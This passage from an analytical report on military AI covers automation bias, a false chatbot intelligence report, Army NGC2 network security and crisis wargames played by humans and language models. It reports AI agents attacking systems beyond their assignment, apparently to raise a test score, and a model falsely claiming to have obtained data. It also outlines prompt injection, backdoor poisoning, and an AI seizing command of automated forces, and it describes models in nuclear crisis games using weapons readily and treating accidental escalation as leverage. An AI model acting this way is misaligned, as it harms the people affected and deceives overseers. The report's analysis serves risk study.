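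The estimates in the third row are the most useful. They come from a statistical model limited to the easier rounds in which the AI gave wrong advice, and are adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The margins of error are fairly wide (15.0–21.3% for the public and 4.4–12.1% for the cadets), but they do not overlap. The percentages in the second row are lower because their totals also include rounds in which the AI was right.

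Kahn and colleagues call the behaviour in the last row "algorithm aversion", or undue distrust of a machine, and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The totals cast doubt on this. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 easier rounds should have had AI advice, and the study counts 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet already had the right answer and the AI agreed, so the cadet had no reason to switch. They acknowledge that someone may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the AI.

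Undue distrust can kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system. Training analysts to distrust AI in general could produce that kind of error instead.

### What the cadets can tell us about the analyst

The cadet study is good evidence that automation bias varies, and that future officers need not be more prone to it than civilians. Kahn and colleagues accept that it does not show that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets volunteered, were better at recognising the aircraft than the civilians, and took the survey three years later, when chatbots were far more familiar. Statistical adjustment cannot remove every such difference.

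It is also weak evidence about this particular analyst, whose task differed in ways that probably made the error easier to make. The cadets had to commit to their own answer before they saw the AI's, so wrong advice could mislead them only by changing their minds. The analyst apparently asked the chatbot first and may not have formed a view yet. The analyst also couldn't inspect the ship's hold from a desk, whereas a cadet could look at the wing again. The AI in the experiment gave a one-word answer, while a chatbot usually gives reasons, which can make a wrong answer more convincing.

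One finding still applies here, with some caution. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser was well tested (8.5% of the time against 4.6%). That is sensible if the description is accurate. But an analyst who receives a chatbot on an official network may assume it has been tested because it is there, even if nobody has tested it on cargo manifests.

Several of CNN's sources said that young analysts trust AI tools more readily. The cadet study doesn't refute this, because it compared young cadets with young civilians and included no older officers. Still, more of the cadets rejected than accepted the statement that AI is more accurate than humans, while the young civilians leaned toward accepting it.

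A low rate of automation bias may not protect an organisation that uses AI constantly. If each wrong answer has a chance $r$ of getting past the analyst who receives it, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent wrong answers gets through is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

With 20 wrong answers, this comes to about 82% if $r$ is the cadets' 8.3%, and about 98% if it is the civilians' 18.2%. Real analysts may do better or worse than either group, but the calculation shows why better training can't replace a second check when the number of questions keeps growing.

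Automation bias also explains only the first half of the episode. The commanders who sent up aircraft apparently did not know they were relying on a chatbot. They trusted a colleague's report in a familiar format, as officers have to do every day, and a course on the weaknesses of AI would not have helped them see that this report needed checking. In their case, the failure was in the procedure that let the report reach them unchecked.

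### If the boarding had gone ahead

Boarding the ship would have been inadvertent escalation, because American commanders would have believed they were stopping a nuclear shipment while Beijing saw an armed raid on an innocent ship. No participant has described what the two governments would have done next, so what follows is reasoning and historical comparison.

An unarmed merchant crew would probably have obeyed, and the search might have ended within hours, but a nervous shot or a helicopter crash could still have killed someone. It would have been more dangerous if a Chinese warship had arrived. China has kept warships on patrol in the Gulf of Aden since 2008, and if one had approached while Americans held the merchant crew, the American and Chinese captains would each have had to guess whether the other meant to fire. The fighting with Iran would have made that harder to judge, because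 American crews in the region were already expecting attacks.

The search would have found nothing, and Washington would then have had to admit the mistake or keep holding the ship while it looked for a justification. Beijing might not have believed an admission. When American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, killing three people, the United States explained that it had the wrong location for its intended target and that its databases did not show the embassy's current address. Many Chinese people still thought the attack was deliberate. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings and Beijing suspended military contacts, but the two countries did not fight.

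An even closer precedent, though one without AI, came in 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks, until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, where Saudi officials and American advisers found none of the chemicals. The US government refused to apologise, and Chinese officials resented the affair for years.

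These cases make "almost started a war" look exaggerated. The Maritime Executive expected "a significant diplomatic incident", which fits the history better. But the earlier disputes don't rule out something worse, since China's navy is far stronger than it was in the 1990s, and neither dispute involved American troops boarding a Chinese ship by force in the middle of another war.

Commanders called off the operation in the last minutes, and even after a boarding they could have released the ship quickly and apologised. The two governments had not yet announced their channel for AI incidents, but they could have spoken through embassies and existing military contacts. Commanders could also have followed the ship and asked for an inspection in port, as the United States did with the Yinhe. That would have given officials days to reread the intelligence, and a false report would have caused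 Washington some embarrassment. If the report had been true, however, the crew might have used the delay to throw the components overboard, which may be why commanders preferred a raid.

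## Cyber attack on an AI-run command network

The chatbot's false report on the Chinese ship was an accident, but an enemy with access to a command network could cause similar errors on purpose and choose when they happened. How far the enemy could get depends on the network's design. The best public example of such a network is the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a prototype that two divisions began testing in 2025.

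The Army's older command software has separate systems for artillery, supplies and airspace. The Army wants NGC2 to replace them with a single body of data that every program can use. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers of NGC2. Radios and satellite terminals move information, servers and cloud computing store it, and a data layer supplies it to every program and runs AI services on it. Applications on top give soldiers a shared map and tools for planning and firing. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), by July 2026 the platform combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors and was built around Lattice, software from the arms manufacturer Anduril.

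### The memo of September 2025

On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed an internal memo about the early NGC2 prototype. "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote, according to a Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or job, and the system kept no record of what users did. It also ran outside companies' programs that the Army had not checked for security. One contained 25 serious flaws, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed to be assessed. Chiulli thought the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy was so likely to get in and stay unnoticed. Chiulli's memo also criticised "a rush to get capabilities into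 the system without actual oversight", which Pomerleau quotes in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns. A Palantir spokesperson said nobody had found vulnerabilities in Palantir's own platform, but Chiulli's main complaints were about access to the whole system and programs from other suppliers. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo had helped the Army rank the weaknesses and reduce them. These replies are plausible, since Anduril had a prototype working eight weeks after it won the contract, and reviewers write such memos to get problems fixed.

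Later tests give outsiders only a partial check on the fixes. According to GAO, the Army's test command reported progress in all four layers after an exercise in January and February 2026, though the exercise had not pushed the communications links to their limit. The test command listed system vulnerabilities as a subject to review at future events. Army Cyber Command, however, told Axios that it had already been assessing the platform's defences alongside the tests for the past year.

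In May, during an exercise in Colorado called Ivy Mass, the Army set 11 cyber teams and a dozen powerful jammers against its own 4th Infantry Division. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces* (2026) details what the jammers achieved. Neither that article nor the Army's own account, *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026), gives a result for the cyber teams, whose work would be the best test of whether Chiulli's concerns still applied.

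The results of the July exercise in the Mojave Desert were more encouraging. Monitoring software detected one application behaving abnormally and automatically cut it off while investigators checked whether somebody had compromised it. Poor connections temporarily left some soldiers without parts of the platform, and others kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use their tablets. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called NGC2 "functional but not optimized", according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, which also announced that the Army was ready to extend the system to more units.

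The Army has therefore probably fixed some of what Chiulli found. Officials say they now scan every application before it enters the system, and the July incident suggests that somebody is monitoring it. But nearly all this evidence comes from people who want the programme to succeed, and none of it shows how much an ordinary user can still open. One later change could even help a thief. Ellis's commanders had the vendors redesign the software to need only one login, because soldiers had been typing long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles. Officials say other controls still run in the background, but if those are weak, anyone who picks up an unlocked tablet has the same access as its owner.

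### What one stolen account can reach

When supply and artillery data were kept in separate systems, an intruder who stole a supply clerk's password could read only the supply data. He had to break into another system to reach the artillery data. If all the data is in one place and every user can open it, the clerk's password gives him access to both.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a division has 2,000 accounts, and an intruder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing any particular one in a year. The chance that he steals at least one is

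$$1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 0.86$$

If every account gives access to everything, the attacker also has an 86% chance of reaching the artillery data. If only 100 accounts give access to that data, the chance drops to about 10%, even though the soldiers are no more careful with their passwords. Both figures assume that each theft is independent, so they would be unreliable if a single trick fooled a whole headquarters.

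The missing logs made the problem worse. When defenders discover a stolen account, they need to know what the intruder opened or changed. Without logs they can't tell, so they have to distrust all the data the intruder could have reached. A headquarters might then stop using a database that is almost entirely correct.

Sharing data has advantages too. Anduril says gun crews using its software in a live-fire test fired within seconds, while crews with older equipment struggled with delays. Defenders also have fewer separate systems to watch. NGC2 can keep working when its links fail, because some vehicles carry enough computing power to run the applications for others nearby. In Ivy Mass, Ellis's armoured vehicle was one of these hubs. Keeping copies of the data on the hubs is a good defence against an outage, but a false entry that spreads to them before anyone spots it will be in those copies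 too.

### How an intruder could corrupt an AI system

An intruder could tamper with the data that an AI system uses, the instructions it follows or the model itself.

A model that is working correctly can still produce wrong results from false data. During Ivy Mass, forward observers carried devices whose software sent target data to the division's map and its artillery program, and an officer then sent the mission to the guns. If an attacker changed a target's location in transit, the map and the artillery program would both show the same wrong location, and the officer would have little reason to doubt it.

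An attacker may be able to give a language model orders by planting a sentence in a document it reads. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because the model receives its operator's orders and the documents as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can also give the model a false account of its task. Burak Oktenli, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, cites an intrusion disclosed in November 2025 in which attackers persuaded a model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. He concludes that commanders should not rely only on limits built into a model, because someone who controls its inputs can often persuade it to ignore them.

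To corrupt the model itself, an attacker usually needs access to its training data or finished files, so the weak point may be a supplier far from any battlefield. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could give a model a hidden trigger, and that larger models did not need noticeably more. Their trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the largest model they tested was small by current standards. A subtler change would be harder to implant, but it would reach every unit that installed the model, and reinstalling the same files would not remove it.

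The remedies differ as well. Staff can replace false data with an older copy if they know when the tampering began, and they can delete a document that contains planted instructions. Replacing a model takes longer, as the Pentagon found when it tried to remove Claude.

### Why false output is harder to notice than an outage

*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. If an AI system is corrupted, that loop keeps running on distorted information, and a headquarters lacks the obvious reason to look for another source that an outage would give it.

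Ivy Mass produced some evidence for this. The opposing force found that it gained more by weakening the division's communications than by cutting them off. Soldiers who knew they were being jammed switched on equipment to find the source, but when the jamming was only partial, they assumed a malfunction and spent their time on repairs. Lieutenant Colonel John Brasher, who led the opposing force, told Breaking Defense that this was "more helpful than just shutting it down", because a brigade that has lost its network soon finds ways around it. The jammers slowed information without falsifying it, so this is indirect evidence about corrupted AI, but the same reasoning applies to an intruder who alters a few reports and leaves the rest alone.

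The Army can train for part of this. Its engineers fitted small devices into vehicles' cables to imitate jamming without transmitting, which forced crews to work out whether the cause was a broken cable, faulty hardware or enemy jamming. According to Feeney's *Emulating the invisible threat* (2026), soldiers normally send two or three reports per exercise about overcoming interference, but in Ivy Mass they sent hundreds. Developers are also writing software that will tell NGC2's users whether a poor connection is caused by a fault or by jamming.

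When false reports are rare, most of the alarms raised by software that looks for them may be mistaken. Suppose a hypothetical network carries 10,000 reports a day and an intruder alters five of them. A detector that catches 90% of the altered reports and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones will raise about 104 alarms a day, of which only four or five will be real. Officers who find that more than nine alarms in ten are mistaken will probably stop checking them carefully. They would do better to check only the reports that could lead to an attack, comparing them with a source outside the network.

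### AI as the intruder

The intrusion that Oktenli cites was also an early sign of how much of this work AI can do. Anthropic disclosed the intrusion and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. Anthropic's model Claude did most of the work against about thirty organisations, from finding weaknesses to collecting passwords, and humans stepped in at only a few points. Anthropic reported that only a few of the attempts succeeded and that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained things it had not.

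The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well advanced AI models can attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, in three of ten attempts. It was the first model to complete the attack, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours.

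This shows that a model can link many steps without help, but not how likely it is to break into a divisional headquarters. The range had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas an alarm in NGC2 can cut an application off. Military radios and specialised software may also be unlike anything in a model's training. On the other hand, the test could understate the danger. A hostile state would combine the model with human experts and stolen passwords and could make many more than ten attempts, and newer models have appeared since April. If programs with hundreds of unexamined flaws are still in use, parts of a military network could be easier to attack than the range.

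In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would reshape cyber operations within months, according to Oktenli. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes an exercise that the Army held with companies at the Pentagon in April 2026, set in a future Indo-Pacific crisis. In the scenario, the enemy used AI to attack Army networks faster than human defenders could respond. The organisers assumed that speed, so the exercise is not evidence that an attacker can reach it.

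Defenders can use the same models, for example to assess the flaws that Chiulli's office had not yet reached. They can install a fix on an office network overnight, but a brigade that is moving and being jammed may have to wait days for it. Attackers could therefore have a temporary advantage where a failure would do the most harm.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

AI agents have also attacked systems that nobody told them to attack. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI disclosed in September that agents had probed US government websites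 over the summer. OpenAI considered the probing serious enough to pause training of its latest models.

Simulations support the same conclusion. The UK institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through their software supply chains, according to a September report in The Next Web. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3% of runs.

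The agents and the government websites were both American, so no foreign government had to guess who was behind the probing. If the agents had instead entered a Chinese military network during a standoff over Taiwan, Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of intruders working together from American servers, which looks a lot like a large state operation. They would have been unlikely to guess that the agents were trying to raise a test score. Washington would have denied ordering the attack whether or not it had. And if the company took a week to recognise its own agents, American officials might not have known the truth when Beijing first asked.

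In the terms used earlier, such an intrusion would be accidental escalation. If China then deliberately disabled an American satellite link to stop what it took for preparations for war, inadvertent escalation could follow.

Most such intrusions would probably end in a protest. States have spied on each other's networks for decades without going to war. When the United States discovered in 2020 that Russian intelligence had spent months inside the networks of several federal departments, it imposed sanctions and expelled diplomats. But American officials had weeks to investigate, and they concluded that the Russians were mainly collecting information. A government that finds an intruder in its missile-warning network during a crisis may not have time to investigate, or any assurance that the intruder is mainly spying.

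### Torges's argument about control at the top

The intruders discussed so far would mislead or alarm a force's commanders. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Stefan Torges (2026) considers an intruder who takes command of the force directly. Torges wrote the essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

When a general orders his forces to take an island, each level below turns the order into smaller ones until somebody steers a landing craft to particular coordinates. The system works because subordinates nearly always comply, but they also keep a little independence. An officer can question an order that doesn't fit what he sees, carry out a reckless one slowly or refuse one that is plainly unlawful, so a corrupt order at the top does not automatically control everyone below.

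Torges then considers the effect of replacing these people with machines that always obey. The change is starting at the bottom of the hierarchy, where the US Air Force plans for one crewed aircraft to direct several autonomous drones. A lead drone could later take a general task, such as suppressing air defences, and divide it among a swarm. If the process continued upward, a single person might command a fully automated force, and whoever captured that position would control all of it. Torges says this could be a foreign hacker, an insider planning a coup, or the AI itself if its goals diverge from those of its operators. The risk grows well before that point, because a handful of command positions is much easier to compromise than a thousand. He expects armed forces to move in this direction anyway, since each will fear falling behind the others.

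His three safeguards come from how nuclear states protect weapons that a few people control. The assessment of the safeguards' limits in the last column below is not his.

| Safeguard | How it works | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | The force acts only on orders that it can authenticate, and engineers harden the systems that carry them | A commander gives a genuine order on the basis of false information |
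| Containment | Each command position can reach only part of the force, and the parts do not all share one weakness | An intruder misuses the part he has captured |
| Soundness of command | More than one party must agree before the force acts, or subordinates refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality | Everyone who checks the order relies on the same false picture |

Torges expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment, because these safeguards protect their control from outsiders and faulty machines. Soundness of command is the safeguard most likely to be missing, because it limits the commander himself and he usually has to agree to it.

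### Testing the argument

The argument depends partly on how often human subordinates stop a bad order, and the record is mixed. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but his superiors replaced him and the troops went. Refusal seems to work best when many people refuse at about the same time, so Torges is right that numbers matter. But his claim that no single mistake or illegal order can cause catastrophe in today's militaries is too confident, particularly for nuclear weapons, which he treats as an exception.

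Military AI would not necessarily obey every order, since an army could train its models to refuse plainly unlawful ones. The models might do so more consistently than frightened soldiers. But if every machine runs the same model, a deception that works on one will probably work on all of them, whereas a thousand officers are unlikely to all believe it.

Oktenli would put the final check outside the model, in a separate mechanism that blocks a serious action unless a human has approved it in time. That would protect against someone who fools the model, but the mechanism could itself become a single point of failure, because an enemy who blocked the approvals could stop the force from fighting. Torges's containment would help if each part of the force had its own mechanism.

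Today's armies are a long way from the force that Torges describes. In Ivy Mass, AI helped soldiers recognise targets, predict what supplies they would need and plan missions, but an officer still sent each fire mission to the guns. In September, the III Armored Corps was receiving only NGC2's communications and computing equipment, and the I Corps was due to start on the full system in October, according to DefenseScoop's *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026). The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but GAO found that it had no detailed schedule for doing so. Even with those units equipped, people would crew most of the tanks and guns.

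A milder version of the problem could arise much sooner, however, because people cannot judge independently if they all rely on the same information. Suppose an intruder relabels a hospital as an ammunition store in the shared data. The general orders a strike, his lawyer approves it and the gun crew fires. All of them are free to refuse, but none has a reason to, because each is acting properly on the information available. Torges mostly counts the humans in a chain of command, which overlooks their dependence on the same data.

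The U.S. Army originally gave its two test divisions different software, one version led by Anduril and the other by Lockheed Martin, so a flaw in one company's product might have spared the other division. In June 2026 the Army put Anduril in charge of a common data layer for both, with Palantir as a partner. This should make it easier for the two divisions to share information. But a serious flaw in that layer would affect both of them, and each division that adopts it later, unless the Army keeps their copies separate enough for one to fail without the others.

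## Simulated crises with human players and language models

No public record exists of a government learning during a nuclear crisis that an enemy could shut down its command system, so researchers have simulated such crises, sometimes with people making the decisions and sometimes with language models. Debates about military AI often mix the two kinds of simulation. Those with human players can show what people do when their command system may be compromised. When models play instead, researchers learn what the models choose or recommend when asked to decide. This is weak evidence about people, and only indirect evidence about an army that uses a model as one adviser among many.

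### The cyber-nuclear wargame

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a wargame that 580 people played in 115 teams. Locations included the US Naval War College, Stanford and Sandia, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory. The players ranged from students to a former head of state. Over half had at least 15 years of professional experience, though only 16% described themselves as nuclear experts.

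Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of Our State, whose neighbour, Other State, was equally strong and had nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up a revolt in a border region and declared the region its own. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using nuclear weapons first. For each scenario, the team wrote a plan that chose from 16 listed actions and explained its aims, and every player then completed a survey.

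The teams differed only in what the organisers told them about each side's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The organisers randomly gave each team an "exploit", a "vulnerability", both or neither. An exploit was a way to hack into Other State's NC3 that would probably work and would stop it launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time. A vulnerability meant that Other State could do the same to the team. The organisers deliberately described a stronger weapon than a real state is likely to have, and they point out that such an attack would probably need a highly centralised target with very few back-ups. In effect, the vulnerable teams were running a nuclear force whose command system had a single point of failure.

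The results do not support strategists' long-standing fear that a government in this position would strike first, before it lost the means to strike. Ashton Carter, later US defense secretary, warned of this in 1987.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Cyber attack on enemy NC3, second scenario | Nuclear attack, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
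| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Just over 30% (with the group below) | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Just over 30% (with the group above) | 0% |

No team launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario, but 9% did in the second, and all of them had the exploit. Almost 90% of the teams with the exploit put their nuclear forces on alert in the second scenario, while the teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so. Many players in those teams said in the survey that the vulnerability had made them more cautious about nuclear weapons.

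### How well the results support the conclusions

Schneider and colleagues conclude that fear of a vulnerable command system creates no immediate incentive to strike first. The evidence for this is good but limited by the number of teams. If the organisers divided the teams evenly, about 27 in the second scenario had only a vulnerability. Suppose that one such team in ten would really strike first. The chance that all 27 would hold back is then

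$$0.9^{27} \approx 0.06$$

The game's results therefore make a general rush to strike first very unlikely, but they cannot rule out an occasional first strike. Several players held back because they doubted that their weapons would launch, and one wrote that they "thought NC3 might be compromised". An enemy who guessed that they had these doubts could feel safer attacking.

The danger of the exploit is better established. The percentages imply that about nine teams launched nuclear attacks. If half of all teams had an exploit and it made no difference, the chance that all nine of those teams would have had one is $1/2^9$, or about 0.2%. The gap between 21% and 11% amounts to perhaps three teams and could easily be luck.

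Schneider and colleagues worry even more about counterforce, attacks on the other side's nuclear forces. In the second scenario, 43 teams described such a campaign in their written plans. Twenty relied on the cyber attack, 19 combined it with other means such as air strikes, and four planned to attack without it. Players often called the cyber attack a "less escalatory option" because it was covert. Other State might have disagreed, because a government that suddenly loses contact with its missiles while enemy aircraft approach has good reason to fear a nuclear strike.

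Part of the result is probably due to players assuming that a game which gives them a special weapon is about using it. But just over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Although the organisers had described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly the same cautious wording, players tended to trust their own exploit and play down their vulnerability. Some teams planned to patch the vulnerability even though their briefing said it was unclear how.

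The third conclusion is that a vulnerability encourages governments to let lower commanders launch nuclear weapons (predelegation) or to automate the launch. The evidence comes from the teams' written plans and is less precise than the counts of alerts and attacks. One team told lower commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3. Another planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch on its own if the country came under nuclear attack or lost the war.

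These orders protected the teams against a deliberate cyber attack but made an accidental war more likely, because a technical fault could now lead to a nuclear launch. A submarine commander who lost contact with the capital would have to judge whether an enemy had caused the silence, with even less information than Ukrainian units had about their failed satellite terminals.

Schneider and colleagues recommend spreading functions across more nodes, with more links between them, partly to make attackers less confident of success. Schneider (2026) later argued that highly centralised command nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while entanglement and complexity make inadvertent or accidental nuclear use more likely. The wargame fits this argument best if the incentive falls mainly on the attacker, because teams that had only a vulnerability showed restraint.

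### What the players never faced

Players in the game read that their command system had a weakness and had time to discuss it, but they did not experience a failure such as a blank screen or a false warning. When Strategic Air Command's telephone lines went dead in 1961, its general sent bombers to the runway. That response resembles the alerts in the game more than the first strikes that Carter feared, but one old case is weak evidence of what a government would do today.

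Each team also wrote only one plan for each scenario, and nobody played Other State's response. This made the 115 teams easy to compare, but it hid the consequences of their choices. A nuclear alert looks cautious in a plan, but in a real crisis the other side might respond with its own alert. Delegated launch authority becomes dangerous only later, when somebody misreads a signal. The wargame can therefore show what people are inclined to do first, but not how the crisis would end.

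Wargames with experienced players have produced little evidence that AI by itself changes their strategy. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on randomised crisis games held in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national-security experience. Varying how much the players knew about a rival power's use of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. But the players did not have to decide whether to believe an AI tool of their own.

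### Payne's games between language models

Schneider also co-wrote the 2024 study with Rivera and colleagues that started the work on language models in military crises. In February 2026, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, took this work much further in *AI Arms and Influence*. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

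On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through conventional fighting and nuclear threats to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score, such as 450 for the first use of a tactical nuclear weapon and 1,000 for all-out war, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions.

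At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself. Claude used these weapons in 86% of its appearances, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Threats rarely made an opponent back down. After a nuclear-level action, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to surrender.

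King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. Payne's paper likewise says that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations, in 95% of the games. Tactical nuclear weapons were also actually used in 95% of the games.

All-out war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases, both involving GPT-5.2, resulted from a rule about accidents.

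### Accidents in Payne's games

Payne included accidents to represent miscommunication, unauthorised acts and technical failures. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more extreme. The game reported the accident to the affected model but showed its opponent only the action. An accident occurred in 86% of the games. Payne set the odds himself, so this figure does not indicate how often real systems fail.

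On the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several tactical strikes and described it as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned this into all-out nuclear war. In the other case, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning. Accidental escalation of this kind shows that a model's restraint may matter little if it stops only one step before disaster, because a single fault can then cause the disaster. A fault at a lower level of escalation usually leaves time to recover.

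It is harder to tell how the opposing models interpreted accidents. The rules hid the cause from them, so they could only infer whether they faced an accident or a deliberate attack. But the reasoning Payne quotes comes from the side that had the accident and shows only what that side expected its opponent to think. GPT-5.2 wrote that one accident had opened a "madman" window, because its opponent might now consider it unpredictable. Gemini planned to use an accident in the same way to secure territory it had gained. Claude once wrote that an accident might have revealed its reluctance to escalate.

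Both of GPT-5.2's worst accidents also came on the final turn, so its opponent had no chance to respond. The quotations still point to a real danger. A human leader would have strong reasons to tell the other side quickly that a launch was a mistake, though the other side might not believe it. GPT-5.2 and Gemini instead described the misunderstanding as an advantage, while Claude expressed concern about what its accident had revealed.

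### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for comparing models, built from 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis, and 25 each concern arms control, stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons, and whether to acquire them. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by placing different real states in the decision-maker's role and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave every prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, which produced about 380,000 answers.

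For each escalation scenario, the model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, use of conventional force, a threat of nuclear force, or use of nuclear force. The researchers shuffled the options every time, since an option's place in the list can affect a model's choice. They did not mark any answer as correct, because experts disagree about such crises. The main score is the share of answers that recommend a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

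That share ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Claude never recommended nuclear use. Gemini recommended it most often, at 1.9% of the time, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all. Restraint in a crisis did not carry over to other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, yet it refused arms-control cooperation more often than five of the other seven.

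The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases they included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear recommendation. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave such mixed recommendations on 42% of prompts. A headquarters that asked such a model only once would see no sign that asking again might produce a very different answer. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

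### Why the nuclear-use figures differ

The studies seem to give wildly different answers to the question of how readily people and models use nuclear weapons.

| | Schneider and colleagues | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Teams of four to six people | A model acting as a national leader | A model advising a state |
| Decisions | One plan per scenario | About 31 per game, counting both sides | One answer per prompt |
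| Nuclear use | None in the first scenario, 9% of plans in the second | 95% of games | Under 2% of answers on escalation |
| What the researchers varied | Cyber exploits and vulnerabilities | Scenario, opponent and random accidents | Acting state and added sentences |

Much of the difference could come from counting. Payne's figure includes any game in which either side used a nuclear weapon on any turn. If each of 31 decisions had the 9% chance seen in the second scenario of the human wargame, and the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one nuclear attack would be

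$$1 - 0.91^{31} \approx 0.95$$

This happens to match Payne's result, and it shows that comparing 95% with 9% is meaningless. It does not show that people are as ready as the models to use nuclear weapons, because a cabinet that refuses once will probably refuse again, and the 9% comes from a scenario in which an enemy had already invaded.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two studies of models. It used nuclear weapons in 9 of its 14 appearances in Payne's games, but recommended using them in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Repeated decisions explain some of the difference, and the rules, the list of options and the role the model had to play may also contribute.

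In at least one direct comparison, Lamparth and colleagues gave the same US-China crisis to national-security experts and to language models in 2024. Payne summarises their finding as the models being significantly more aggressive. The game had no nuclear options, and the models tested are now old.

### How the wording changes the answer

GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's games depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. Without one, it was cautious and lost all its games against other models. With a deadline, it won three-quarters of its games, and its median peak score on the hidden scale rose from 175 to 900. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not be the whole explanation.

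Other details of the prompts also affected the models' reasoning. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable and dramatic, and models playing that leader wrote about using their unpredictability. In another game, Claude justified a nuclear threat partly by citing the line "this opportunity may not come again" from its scenario. One would expect this from a system that follows instructions, and it makes it hard to tell how much of a model's apparent personality would carry over to a different game.

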